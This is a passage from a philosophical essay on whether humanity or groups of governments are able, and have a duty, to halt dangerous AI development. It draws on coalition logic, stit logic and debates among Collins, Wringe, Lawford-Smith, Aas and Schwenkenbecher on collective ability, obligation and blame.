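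Under Pinkert's definition, what a group is able to do depends on what its members believe. If A and B see "we both stop" as the only plan, and each believes that its own part is necessary, they are able to halt AI in year 1. If one prefers a cap on computing power and the other a ban on certain experiments, no single plan may stand out. They could still hold a conference to choose one, and if both expected it to work, they would be able to halt AI in stages. Wringe sees strong reasons to think that humanity at large doesn't meet Pinkert's condition on beliefs. For example, an engineer who expects a colleague to take over her work if she resigns doesn't believe that her resignation is necessary or that it would achieve anything. Wringe also rejects the condition, partly because it would excuse people too easily. On Pinkert's view, a campaign for one particular treaty could make people able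 to stop AI, whereas on Collins's it could only persuade them to use an ability they already had.

### Degrees of ability

On Collins's account, ability comes in degrees because robustness does. A group is more able to produce an outcome the more reliably that outcome follows across the different situations in which the members do their parts. She says the East Germans of 1989 were more able to bring down the Wall than those of 1969 if their efforts would have secured its fall more robustly. Schwenkenbecher, who grew up in East Germany, recalls that high stakes and pervasive surveillance made resistance hard to organise, and that protests took off only once there was a critical mass. But fear that keeps people at home doesn't make them less able in Collins's sense, because that ability depends on what would happen if they came out. The police reduce it only to the extent that they could defeat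 the people who came out.

The same distinction matters for a halt. Suppose that every bloc sincerely tries to stop its developers, but has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a secret laboratory. If these failures are independent, the chance of a complete halt is about 90 per cent with two blocs, 86 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Adding twenty outside builders in year 4, each with the same chance of failing to stop by mistake, lowers it to 29 per cent. If the members of the group are individual people instead, the staff of the secret laboratory are members too, and they are able to stop. Their laboratory then shows only that some members are not doing their part, and no longer makes the halt less robust. Whether the ability to halt AI shrinks over these years therefore depends partly on whether the group is four governments or everyone.

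Collins gives no number at which a group stops being able. She thinks the threshold probably varies with the stakes, and that there will be unclear cases, as there are with baldness. High stakes could push the threshold either way. A 29 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe would be well worth taking, but someone deciding whether it is safe to rely on a halt might find even 81 per cent too low.

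### What humanity inherits from smaller groups

Suppose Anna and Berta, two journalists who work independently, each know a different scandalous fact about the government, which would fall if both facts came out. Together they are able to bring it down. Collins adds Carol, a journalist who knows nothing scandalous. The three of them are also able to bring down the government, because Carol can stay out of the way. Humanity is able to do so for the same reason. A larger group has the abilities of the groups within it, as long as its other members are able not to interfere.

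In Carol's case, staying out of the way requires no sacrifice. But humanity also includes the ministers and the police, who would have to let the story appear. In year 1 of the four-bloc example, humanity inherits from A and B the ability to keep dangerous AI from being built that year. C and D have nothing to give up, since they cannot build it yet. By year 3, they would have to close their own laboratories. "Humanity can stop dangerous AI" may be true in both years, but in year 1 it means only that two governments can.

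On Aas's account, it is less certain that a group can do whatever a smaller group within it can do. If Carol tried to help Anna and Berta, she might ask the wrong official a question and give them away, so the three might fail together even though the two would succeed without her. Likewise, adding members to a group can make it harder to agree on a halt, even when the new members are not needed for it.

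### Whether such an ability is too cheap

Collins admits that it may often be pointless or unhelpful to say that humanity can bring down the government. The same worry applies to a halt. In her sense, humanity is able to end all war and theft immediately, because everyone is able to refrain from them, but nobody would make plans that rely on this ability.

Collins still thinks that the broad sense has a political use, because it stops people from saying they can't do something when they just don't want to. A government that calls AI development unstoppable, for example, may be describing its own policy. But she denies that humanity can have obligations, because it cannot make decisions, and she concedes that an ability may be relevant to obligation only if its owner can willingly exercise it. By that standard, the fact that everyone could refrain doesn't yet show that humanity could stop.

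Albertzart would drop talk of "our" abilities, which she calls "vague, and unhelpful". On her account, joint ability is a relation between particular agents. Hanno may be able to dance a pas de deux with partners of a certain height and skill, but he can't dance one with Jane while her leg is broken, or if she refuses. Similarly, A may be able to run a joint halt with a willing partner, but not with B while B is unwilling. On this view, B's unwillingness limits what A can do with B, whereas Collins treats unwillingness as a failure to use an ability. Anyone who says "we can" must also say who has to act with whom.

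Albertzart's account covers large groups through what she calls *iterated abilities*, which are abilities to create further abilities. A violin teacher, for example, can give a pupil the ability to play. She argues that the well-off people of the industrial countries cannot act jointly on climate change, but that smaller groups of them can act together to turn the whole into a group agent that could. In year 2 of the four-bloc example, A, B and C may have no way to halt AI this month, while a few of their officials can start talks that would lead to an inspectorate, which could then make a halt work. On this reading, "humanity can still stop dangerous AI" means that people alive now can take the first step in a series where each step would make the next possible. The claim could become false even while every laboratory in A, B and C could still close, if nobody could get the three governments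 to negotiate any longer.

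## When a joint course of action counts as an option

A negotiator for bloc A needs to know whether halting AI is a *collective option*, a joint course of action that is open to a group in a sense that makes it worth deliberating about. The negotiator learns very little from hearing that humanity is able to halt AI in Collins's broad sense of "able".

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that some combination of everyone's actions would halt AI. The second is that some coalition has a plan that would halt AI whatever outsiders do. The third, and most demanding, is that the coalition's members also know which plan that is. Someone facing a locked safe has a plan that would open it, which is to dial the right numbers, but opening the safe isn't much of an option if they don't know the numbers.

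### Effective coalitions

*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) proposed a formal language, now called coalition logic, for describing what groups can secure. Its central formula, ⟨C⟩φ, means that coalition C can ensure that φ is true. A coalition is any set of players, even if they have never met or agreed on anything. It is *effective* for an outcome if its members have a joint strategy that guarantees that outcome.

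The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the early voting rules of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve of the seventeen votes, so the three large states were an effective coalition. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others' votes came to exactly eleven, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. No country alone could force or block a decision. By contrast, anyone who can build dangerous AI can prevent a halt.

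*A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly 2001) analyses what groups can achieve separately from what they want. A and B can therefore be effective for a halt that neither wants. Pauly's definition is still stricter than Collins's, because an effective coalition must be able to succeed whatever everyone outside it does. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders, so this requirement adds nothing in its case. The claim that a coalition can halt AI is therefore informative only if the coalition excludes someone.

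*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions in standard coalition logic: every coalition always has some joint action available, two separate coalitions can always carry out their joint actions together, and the actions of all the players settle the outcome. The last two are doubtful for a halt to AI development. Country A may be able to send inspectors into country B's laboratories, and B may be able to close its borders, but both can't happen at once. An honest search can also miss a secret laboratory through bad luck. A coalition of governments might therefore be unable to strictly guarantee a halt, even if it would very probably succeed.

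### One inspection team and two sites

Suppose that the parties to a halt have one inspection team, and that a developer is hiding a project at one of two sites. Each side chooses a site without knowing the other's choice.

| | Project in the north | Project in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Team goes north | Found | Missed |
| Team goes south | Missed | Found |

Neither of the team's choices finds the project in both cases, but for each hiding place there is a choice that would find it. Game theorists distinguish two kinds of effectivity that differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every":

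- *Alpha-effectivity*: there is a plan that succeeds against every response.
- *Beta-effectivity*: for every response, there is a plan that succeeds against it.

The team is beta-effective for finding the project but not alpha-effective. Pauly's logic uses alpha-effectivity. Beta-effectivity is enough to find the project if the team learns the site before it sets out, perhaps from satellite images, and the developer can't then move the project. A second team would make the inspectors alpha-effective, since they could visit both sites. If the single team chooses a site by coin toss, it has a 50% chance of finding the project wherever it is. That might deter a cautious developer, but the team isn't guaranteed to find the project, and the developer isn't guaranteed to keep it hidden.

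An argument that every way of cheating on a treaty has a countermeasure establishes only beta-effectivity. The parties may have to choose their countermeasures before they know how anyone will cheat.

### Who can halt AI and who can block it

In the four-bloc example, let a halt in a given year mean that nobody builds dangerous AI that year, and suppose that each bloc can control its own developers. The coalitions of blocs that are effective for a halt are then as follows:

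| Year | Effective coalitions of blocs | Who can block a halt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B, with or without C and D | A or B |
| 2 | A, B and C, with or without D | A, B or C |
| 3 | All four together | Any bloc |
| 4 and after | None | Any bloc, or any outside builder |

The number of effective coalitions falls from four to two, then one, then none. In year 4, the blocs and all the outside builders are still effective together, but that group includes everyone who could break the halt.

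A halt is not an option for any single bloc in any year. In year 1, A can prevent a halt by carrying on, so B, C and D together cannot ensure one. Pauly calls this requirement *regularity*, meaning that if a coalition can ensure something, the players outside it cannot ensure the opposite. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) formalises ten readings of the principle that ought implies can. On one reading, an agent can have a duty to bring something about only if it has control, meaning that it can both bring the thing about and prevent it. In year 1, A and B together have this control over a halt, while A alone can only prevent one.

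A coalition's powers can change from one state of the world to the next, and Pauly distinguishes what it can achieve immediately from what it can maintain throughout. In year 1, A and B can halt AI immediately. But they can maintain the halt by themselves only if they can keep C and D from acquiring the means to build dangerous AI, which C will otherwise have in year 2 and D in year 3. All four blocs together could maintain it through year 3. For a longer halt, they would also have to win over the outside builders or keep them from starting.

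Whether A and B would use their power depends on what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an outcome as stable if no coalition can secure something that all its members prefer. Suppose A and B have the payoffs of the two developers in the first section. Both going on is unstable even in the cooperation problem, because each gets 2 and together they can secure 4 each by stopping. A halt is stable by this test, since a bloc that goes on can't be sure of getting more than 2. But a halt is not a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, because A gets 5 by going on if B stays stopped.

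### Knowing which plan to follow

A and B may also have several ways of halting AI. Suppose that they can ban large AI projects or cap computing power. Either policy works if both adopt it, but a ban leaves a larger margin of safety. If they choose differently, developers exploit the gaps and the halt fails. The payoffs, which are the same for both blocs, form a *Hi-Lo game*, in which both players prefer the same one of two matching outcomes:

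| | B bans | B caps |
|---|---|---|
| A bans | 2 | 0 |
| A caps | 0 | 1 |

*Stit logic* is a logic of action named after the phrase "seeing to it that". A group sees to it that something is true if its members' actions are enough to ensure it, whatever anyone else does. In the philosopher John Horty's version, one action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever other agents do, and better in at least one case. An agent ought to see to it that something is true if every action that no other action dominates would ensure it.

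By this standard, neither A nor B has a duty to choose the ban, because each does better by banning if the other bans and by capping if the other caps, so neither option dominates. But the pair has no outsiders to account for, and "both ban" gives the highest payoff of its four joint actions. The pair therefore ought to see to it that both ban, even though neither bloc has that duty individually. The individual duties are absent because the cap is a workable second-best policy. If it were worth nothing, the ban would dominate it and each bloc would have its own duty to ban.

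This holds only if we ignore what the blocs believe about each other. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) adds duties to do what is best given one's beliefs. If A thinks that B will ban with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 2*p* from banning and 1 − *p* from capping, so A ought to ban whenever *p* is above one third.

*The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) reaches a similar result in a simpler model where outcomes are either ideal or not. Angela and Bob can save a drowning person if they both swim or if they both take a dinghy, but not if they split up. As an individual, Angela does as well as she can whichever she chooses. Once the two adopt a plan to swim, however, she also has a *member obligation*, a duty to do her part in the plan. If she takes the dinghy, she still fulfils her individual obligation but breaks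 her member obligation.

Tamminga and Hindriks assume that once the members adopt a plan, this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The members then have the knowledge that a collective option seems to need. In *Collective Obligations, Group Plans and Individual Actions* (Tamminga and Duijf 2017), the members design a plan and adopt it publicly, which changes the context in which each of them decides. A and B can do this at a summit, but outside builders who don't know about each other cannot.

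The problem can be worse when an agent belongs to several groups, because the groups' duties may conflict. In another of Tamminga and Hindriks's examples, Angela and Bob can save someone by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte can do it by taking the dinghy. As a pair, Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to, and Bob can't do his part in both. The three together have neither a duty to swim nor a duty not to, so they need to choose a plan. B could be in Bob's position if A and C wanted it to join incompatible treaties.

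### Professor Procrastinate

People may know which plan to follow and still not carry it out. Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits Holly Smith with the original version, from 1978.

A graduate student asks a professor for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the comments, the student gets no offer. The professor can agree and write them, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to write them.

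*Possibilists* say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she can carry out over her life. *Actualists* say she ought to decline, because things would actually go better if she declined than if she agreed. The two sides disagree about which of the things she can do count as relevant options when working out what she ought to do, though they may agree about what she can do.

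A and B could face a group version of the problem. The best outcome is that they sign a treaty and keep it. The second best is that they refuse to sign and maintain their existing precautions. The worst is that they sign, relax their precautions and secretly break the treaty. They are able to keep the treaty, but they would break it if they signed. If we treat the pair as a single agent, an actualist would advise against signing and a possibilist would recommend it.

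When A plans only its own part, possibilism tells it to do its part in the best course of action that A itself can carry out. A can't make B's choices, so even a possibilist can let A treat B's cheating as a fact to plan around. But a possibilist can't let A treat its own future cheating that way, since A can choose not to cheat.

### Are predicted refusals fixed or open?

The main reason to treat refusals as fixed is that ignoring them can be disastrous. If A closes its laboratories because of a treaty that B will break, B may build dangerous AI with less to stop it. Smith argued that if an agent would not do something later whatever she intended now, it is pointless to count it as an option, because she couldn't act on advice to do it. The philosopher Christopher Woodard gives the example of a nervous flier who would not board the plane if he bought a ticket. It would be best for him to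 buy the ticket and fly, but buying it seems foolish.

Possibilists reply that people can have a second, conditional duty. A and B ought to sign the treaty and keep it, but if they are not going to keep it, they ought not to sign. Possibilists also deny that the best advice is always to do what one ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, so one should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right.

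Treating refusals as open, as Collins's broad sense of ability does, keeps people from using their own unwillingness as an excuse. That excuse is especially tempting in a group, where each member can point to the others. In the coordination problem from the first section, if each bloc goes on because it expects the other to, both forecasts come true and each bloc gets 2 instead of 4, although together they could have made both forecasts false. Simple actualism also gives the pair incompatible duties. It implies that they ought to sign and keep the treaty, since that is better than the alternatives, and that they ought not to sign it.

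*Probabilism* offers a middle position that treats the agent's future choices as still open. Similarly, A can assign probabilities to B's choices instead of predicting a single one. If B stops with probability *p*, then in the coordination problem A expects 4*p* from stopping and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from going on. Stopping is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds, but in the cooperation problem it is not better for any value of *p*.

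A group that can decide together can reasonably treat a member's refusal as changeable if the members would do something now that could prevent it. A and B might be unwilling to keep a treaty that relies on trust, but willing to admit inspectors before either closes a laboratory. If the inspections would then keep both from cheating, the halt is an option for them despite the original forecast. If nobody can get them to take such a step, A has to plan around B's refusal. B's government can't treat its own refusal as fixed, because it can still decide to comply.

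## Whether humanity can have a duty to stop, and be blamed for failing

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held described seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles him while the other five look on and do nothing. Within five minutes the victim is dead. None of the five could have overpowered the attacker alone, but two or more acting together very probably could have, without serious injury. Held thought people would consider the five morally responsible for failing to act as a group.

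The five had no leader and no procedure for making decisions, so they were an unorganised group. If Held is right, a group can be to blame without being an agent, and humanity might be to blame if it fails to stop dangerous AI. In a simpler case, invented here, there is no attacker, but a car has rolled onto a man. Four bystanders could lift it off him, but only together, and they watch him die. No bystander had a duty to lift the car, since none could lift it alone, yet it is hard to believe that nobody had a duty to save him.

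Held's claim is about blame after the event, while most of the later debate is about duties before it. Lawford-Smith connects the two by arguing that it is unfair to blame someone for something they had no duty to avoid. She imagines a hundred people dropping litter into a small lake, one person each day, until the pollution kills all the fish. None knows about the others. Each had a duty not to litter, but neither any individual nor the group could have had a duty not to kill all the fish, so she concludes that the hundred are not responsible as a group for their deaths. AI developers are like the people at the lake in that each creates only part of the danger, but they know about each other, as the subway passengers did.

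### The agency objection

The main argument against giving humanity any duties is what Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, calls the agency objection. Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

1. A duty to do something requires the ability to do it.
2. Only agents have the relevant kind of ability.
3. Humanity is not an agent.
4. So humanity has no duty to stop dangerous AI.

Some philosophers deny that duties require ability, and if they are right, the objection fails. Wringe accepts for the sake of argument that duties require ability, and he also accepts that humanity is not an agent. But he disputes that only agents have the relevant ability.

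Lawford-Smith defends that claim with the example of a student who misses a protest because her flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. The student can't come, in the sense that excuses her, because she would not succeed if she tried, even though her being at the protest is consistent with the laws of nature. Lawford-Smith argues that this sense of "can" doesn't fit an unorganised group, since it is hard to say what would count as the group trying.

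She also considers a weaker test, on which a group can do something if it would reliably happen. Like Collins's definition of ability, this excludes flukes. But it doesn't exclude Held's passengers, because decent people who see an attack may quite reliably act together. Lawford-Smith gives a stronger example, of prisoners in a labour camp who are all prepared to die for each other's freedom. They can't communicate, but one act of defiance could set off an uprising. She suggests that shared norms may organise such people well enough to make them a group agent. But she prefers to say that each person has a duty to respond to what the others are doing, which leaves nothing for a group duty to explain. She adds that spontaneous action works only when people share an aim and can see what to do. She thinks climate change doesn't meet these conditions. A halt to AI doesn't either, since a minister,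 a chip maker and an engineer would all have to do different things.

### Wringe's replies

Wringe's simplest reply is that a group may need only the potential to become an agent. If I owe you money and have no cash on me, I still have a duty to pay, provided that I can go to the bank. Similarly, humanity might have duties now if it could organise itself to carry them out, and it is hard to show by reasoning alone that the world's population could never do so. One might object that organising itself would already be an action, and only agents can act. Wringe answers that, if this were right, no group agent could ever have come into existence. Individuals found companies, so a company doesn't have to act before it exists.

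That seems right about companies. But the borrower who walks to the bank is the same person who owed the money, whereas a future world organisation may not be the same thing as today's eight billion people. So Wringe has to say that humanity is already unified enough to owe something. He points out that people can form a unit passively, like the passengers on a train or the dispirited supporters of a losing football team. The dispute is over whether that sort of unity is enough for a group to have a duty.

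His later reply concerns the word "can". When several people can lift a heavy rock together, we say that *they* can lift it, although none of them could lift it alone and they need not form an agent. Wringe argues that this plural "can" also matters for excuses. Suppose that a boat carrying some passengers who can swim and some who can't is sinking near the shore. The crew could bring it in if the swimmers jumped out, but there is no time to set up a procedure for deciding. If the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say, "We had no duty to save them, because we couldn't." By contrast, suppose that a demonstration gets no news coverage, and that it would have been too small to make the news even if everyone who stayed away had come. Those people have a good excuse for the lack of coverage.

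The boat is a strong case against the claim that only agents can do things in the sense that matters for duty. But it doesn't establish that the swimmers had a duty as a group. Wringe himself calls that explanation attractive but not compulsory, and Lawford-Smith could say that each swimmer had a duty to jump if enough others would. Each swimmer also knows what to do, while an engineer who wants to help bring about a halt may not know whether to resign, campaign or stay and argue.

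Besides ability, the agency objection concerns who can be addressed. People make claims about duties partly to influence what somebody does, so it seems there must be somebody to address, and nobody can address humanity as one might address a government. Wringe agrees that every duty needs an addressee, but denies that the addressee must be the one who has the duty. If young children at a theatre ought to be quiet, one tells their parents, who then acquire a different duty, to keep the children quiet. Similarly, he suggests, the German people in 1945 may have had a duty to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice when no German state existed that could do it. No individual German could try anybody, but each could help build a state with courts. If humanity had a duty to stop dangerous AI, individuals would likewise have a duty to help create something capable of stopping it.

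The analogy with parents is weaker than it looks, because parents have authority over their children and nobody has authority over humanity. The German case avoids this problem, but one could describe it without a group duty by saying that each German ought to have helped because justice was important. Wringe maintains that group duties explain individual ones and can't simply be reduced to them. Lawford-Smith thinks the good an organised group could do explains the individual duties instead. She admits that she and Wringe recommend much the same conduct.

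They may still disagree about what happens when people despair. On Pinkert's view, people can do something together only if they believe in a particular way of doing it. Wringe objects that if duties required this kind of ability, anyone could reduce a group's duties by spreading pessimism. A developer that convinced everybody that the AI race was unstoppable would free everybody, including itself, from any shared duty to stop the race. The developer might have done wrong by spreading pessimism, but Wringe's point is that nobody should be able to escape a serious duty so easily.

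### Being ready if others are

Aas asks what the members of a group would have to do if the group had a duty. He imagines a towing company in which the owner provides a truck and somewhere to leave the cars, the dispatcher takes calls and the driver does the towing. The driver has no duty to hitch up a car if there is nowhere to take it, so perhaps each member ought to do their part only if the others do theirs. But if none of them cares about the job, nobody does their part, and on this view nobody has done anything wrong. As the philosopher Robert Goodin points out, people could then excuse each other simply by all being badly motivated.

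Lawford-Smith had proposed a stricter rule, under which each member must either do their part or reasonably believe that doing it would be futile because the others won't do theirs. Aas tests this rule on the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. The guards could easily kill the tyrant together, but they can't conspire, and a guard who strikes alone will suffer horribly. No guard is sure enough of the others to begin. But each knows that the others are disgusted too, so none can reasonably believe that the others would refuse. Under Lawford-Smith's rule, all the guards would be at fault unless they attacked. Aas thinks that the guards together have a duty to kill Caligula, but that no single guard has a duty to start.

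In a second version, some of the guards would lose their nerve if an attempt began. All the guards behave in the same way and have the same beliefs about each other, but Aas thinks that only those who would falter are at fault. What they lack is readiness. He therefore proposes that a group has a duty to do something if and only if two conditions hold:

- Its members have a duty to be ready to do their parts, once they are sure enough that enough others will do theirs.
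- If they all live up to this duty, the group is sufficiently likely to succeed.

He returns to his example of the beachgoers and the drowning swimmer to show three ways such a claim can fail. There may be sharks, so nobody has to be willing to go in. Too few of the beachgoers may be able to swim. Or they may have no common language, in which case nobody is to blame when the swimmer drowns.

For AI, this means that what a developer does matters less than what it would do if it were confident that its rivals would stop. In the coordination problem from the first section, each developer would then stop too, but in the cooperation problem it would go on. A developer that would go on was failing in its duty all along if a halt was important enough to outweigh what it gained by continuing, even if its rivals never stopped.

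Readiness has to be more than a promise to follow. If A and B will each stop once the other has, both may wait forever. Goodin therefore suggests a more complicated commitment, roughly "I will if you will, and if you will if I will." Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is a good start by this standard. But somebody also has to get the other companies and countries to join, and Aas says members must be ready to remove such obstacles.

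Aas thinks the people of the world might well have duties of this kind. Being badly organised today does not rule this out if they could become organised in time. He offers his conditions as a conjecture, though, and it is not obvious what they add by assigning a duty to the group as well, since the members' readiness may already explain everything that each of them ought to do.

### Duties held jointly

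Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, assigns duties to people jointly rather than to groups. In her example, five passers-by come across a car crash. Two secure the site, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. The five are not an agent, so they can't have a duty as a group, and none of them could save the driver alone. But they can have the duty together, much as two people can dance together without either dancing both parts or the pair becoming a separate dancer. She concludes that Held's passengers are individually guilty of failing in a joint duty, and that the group as such is not guilty.

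People can have a joint duty only if they are able to act jointly, which requires them to share a goal and each to believe that the others will contribute. Five million people who cut their carbon emissions act jointly if they belong to a campaign and rely on each other, but if each does so privately, without thinking about the others, their efforts only add up. Schwenkenbecher thinks that people scattered around the planet have very limited opportunities to act jointly, so humanity can't have a joint duty to mitigate climate change or end poverty. The same reasoning would count against a joint duty to halt AI.

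Her reason is empirical, as she says the limits of joint action depend on people's circumstances. In year 1 of the four-bloc example, A and B can telephone each other and negotiate, so their governments could have a joint duty to stop. By year 3 the duty would have to include C and D, and in year 4 it might lapse because the outside builders can't find each other. A joint duty could also arise later if communication improved. Even in her later, more sympathetic book, as Collins points out, she writes that citizens' duties about such problems will often be collective "only in a very weak sense".

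### Duties and decisions

Collins thinks humanity has many abilities, so she can't use the agency objection as it stands. She argues instead that only something that can make decisions can have a duty, and that an unorganised group can't make decisions. She looks at three ways such a group might seem to make them.

*Aggregation.* Suppose everyone on Earth decides that humanity will halt AI, perhaps because they see others doing the same. Collins says these are billions of decisions with the same content. Each person controls only their own, and "humanity decided" explains nothing that "each human decided" doesn't explain better. If a few people disagreed, nothing would settle whether humanity had still decided, because humanity has no rule that a majority is enough. A group that adopted such a rule would be on its way to becoming an agent. This seems convincing. If half of these people changed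 their minds the next day, there would also be no fact about whether humanity had reversed its decision.

Collins argues that when debate leads all the members of a group to the same aim, each member has still made up their own mind. On an internet forum, for example, some members might persuade or pressure the rest until they all share an aim. The debate belongs to the group in a way that separate decisions don't, and it helps explain the result. But even a member who promises to do whatever the others do is following their decisions, not a decision of the forum. A worldwide public debate about AI could therefore change billions of minds without humanity deciding anything.

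*Conditional commitment.* In an example from the philosopher David Velleman, one person says, "I'll go for a walk if you will," and another replies, "Then I will." Neither statement would have settled the matter alone, so perhaps the two people have decided together. Collins objects that a driver may resolve to turn left if the car in front does, without the two drivers making a joint decision. Velleman requires the statements to be public and the second to respond to the first, which excludes most such cases. Collins still doubts that a string of messages is a single decision. The messages help to cause what each person does, but so do many things that aren't decisions.

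Collins's case is weakest here. If A and B tell each other "we will stop if you will", they settle something that neither could have settled alone, and it is natural to call that deciding together. But this does little to show that humanity can have a duty, since eight billion people can't exchange promises like this. Collins allows that joint duties are more plausible for two people than for a huge group.

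Collins argues that a duty requires the ability to decide. People make demands of adults, companies and states, which can decide how to respond, but not of infants or volcanoes. Duties are supposed to guide action, and they do so by prompting decisions. One could reply that humanity has duties but always has an excuse for not fulfilling them. Collins answers that an excused duty still has consequences, such as a reason to apologise or make amends, and that these don't arise for a creature that can't decide.

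She makes a similar point against giving the duty to humanity's members jointly. If God or aliens announced "halt climate change" through a giant loudspeaker, any individual who heard it would feel that it demanded more than they could do. The same would be true of "halt AI". Wringe could reply that the announcement does give guidance, because it tells people to look for ways to organise. An order to a company to cut its costs also needs somebody to turn it into particular tasks. But a company has managers whose job is to do this, and none of the loudspeaker's listeners has that job. Collins concludes that each agent has its own duty arising from the danger, and that this is the most we can say.

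### Duties to organise, and Slice and Patch

Even if humanity has no duty to halt AI, individuals may have duties to help form a body that could. Lawford-Smith, taking up a proposal by Collins, lists what this involves: showing that one is willing to cooperate if others are, taking the first step or responding when others do, and persuading those who hold back. A single person can do these things, often with little effort, and sometimes a nod or a name added to an online list is enough. A government has more demanding options, such as proposing talks or offering to admit inspectors.

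These duties don't guarantee success. Even if everyone is willing, they may disagree about what to do or who should lead. They may also have no reason to signal if they know that nobody will respond. Lawford-Smith replies that people can at least signal alone, whereas they can't complete the joint task that way, and that signalling requires little sacrifice, so they have fewer excuses. She also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if nobody controlled the outcome, we can lament the suffering but can't call it *avoidable*. After an AI catastrophe, she could say that many people had failed to help organise a halt, but not that humanity could have prevented what happened.

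Aas illustrates the worry about futility with a group of beachgoers who are too lazy to save a swimmer. Each can tell that trying to organise the others would achieve nothing. If their only duties were to organise, it would be hard to say what any of them did wrong. Aas answers that each should have been willing to help save the swimmer if the others were.

The philosopher David Estlund gives a simple case of the problem. A patient will die unless a surgeon, Slice, operates and an assistant, Patch, stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both men go golfing instead, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice ought not to operate, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has no reason to come in, because there will be no wound. Something has gone badly wrong when the patient dies, but it is hard to say that either man failed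 to do what he ought to have done, because each was right to stay away given that the other would.

Two governments can be in the same position. If A closed its laboratories while B carried on, A would gain nothing and might make things worse, and the same is true for B. Each has a good argument for continuing only because the other is continuing.

Aas's account explains much of the puzzle. Slice wasn't ready to operate if Patch came, and Patch wasn't ready to stitch, so both were at fault. If either had been willing, he would also have had a reason to phone the other. But the patient would still have died if only one of them had been ready, so each can admit to a bad attitude and still deny that the patient died because of him. Estlund concludes that there can be a moral requirement on people together that is not an obligation of any agent. This captures the sense that the two men failed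 the patient, but Collins would ask whom such a requirement is supposed to guide.

### Blame and regret after a missed halt

Suppose that in year 1 of the four-bloc example A and B could have negotiated a halt that lasted, but neither wanted one, and that by year 4 nobody can organise one any more. The five views then seem to have these implications:

| View | Did humanity have a duty to stop AI? | Who is to blame? |
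|---|---|---|
| Lawford-Smith | No | A and B separately, for not helping to organise a halt |
| Collins | No | A and B separately, for neglecting their own duties; she leaves open whether humanity is to blame as well |
| Schwenkenbecher, in 2013 | No, but A and B had a joint duty | A and B separately, for failing in that joint duty |
| Aas | Yes, if people's readiness would probably have led to a halt | A and B as a pair, and each of them for not being ready |
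| Wringe | Yes, if its members could together have brought a halt about | Humanity, and those of its members who could have helped and did not |

The two governments are to blame on all of these views, which differ more about everyone else. For Lawford-Smith, a voter in C who never thought about AI is at fault only if there was something useful the voter ought to have done. Wringe would say the same about the voter's own conduct, but would add that the voter belongs to a group that failed in its duty.

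Blaming humanity may serve a purpose even though humanity can't feel guilty or mend its ways. Wringe cites Pettit's argument that blaming a group that isn't yet an agent can help turn it into one. Telling people that "we" are failing to deal with AI might encourage them to set up a body that could. This reason for blaming humanity is much weaker once a halt is no longer possible.

In another version of the story, both governments want a halt. Each would stop if it could check that the other had stopped, but no inspectorate exists, and by the time they recognise the danger it is too late to set one up. If nobody could reasonably have seen the danger sooner, then on most of these views no one is to blame. The governments are in the same position as the beachgoers who wanted to save the swimmer but had no common language.

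Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that people who could have helped prevent a harm can fittingly feel a kind of collective regret about it. This holds even if no individual or group agent was in a position to prevent the harm, as long as a suitable group agent could have been formed. He takes this to suggest that groups that are not agents can have duties. In the changed story, a diplomat who did nothing wrong could fittingly regret that "we" never created an inspectorate in time.

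This contradicts what Collins says about excuses. Both treat regret as evidence of a duty, but she thinks that when a group can't decide, there is nothing to regret in this way. Regret may be weaker evidence than either of them needs. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels a regret that a bystander would not. His regret is fitting, although he broke no duty. The diplomat's regret could be like the driver's, and would then show that the diplomat was involved in the failure, not that humanity had a duty to stop.

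Whichever of them is right, Wringe's condition that a suitable body could have been formed still matters. The diplomat can grieve over the catastrophe, as one might over an earthquake, even if there was never any way to create an inspectorate, but if there was a way and nobody saw it, the diplomat can also regret that people didn't work together to create one.

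## Political feasibility and how it changes over time

*Feasibility* is how far the agents concerned can bring about an outcome from their current position. It matters while there is still time to act and also afterward, because a diplomat can regret that nobody created an inspectorate only if somebody could have. People who call a halt infeasible often say that governments will not agree to it, which could mean that governments are unable to agree or only that they don't want to.

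### Hard and soft constraints

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, sets out an account that she developed with the philosopher Pablo Gilabert. *Hard constraints*, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out. *Soft constraints*, such as economic systems, institutions and culture, make success less likely, but people can overcome them. She uses P(O | A) for the probability of an outcome O given an action A, and defines two kinds of feasibility:

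- *Binary feasibility*: O is feasible if some agent has an action A for which P(O | A) is above zero.
- *Scalar feasibility*: O is feasible to the degree P(O | A), where A is the best action that any agent has for producing O.

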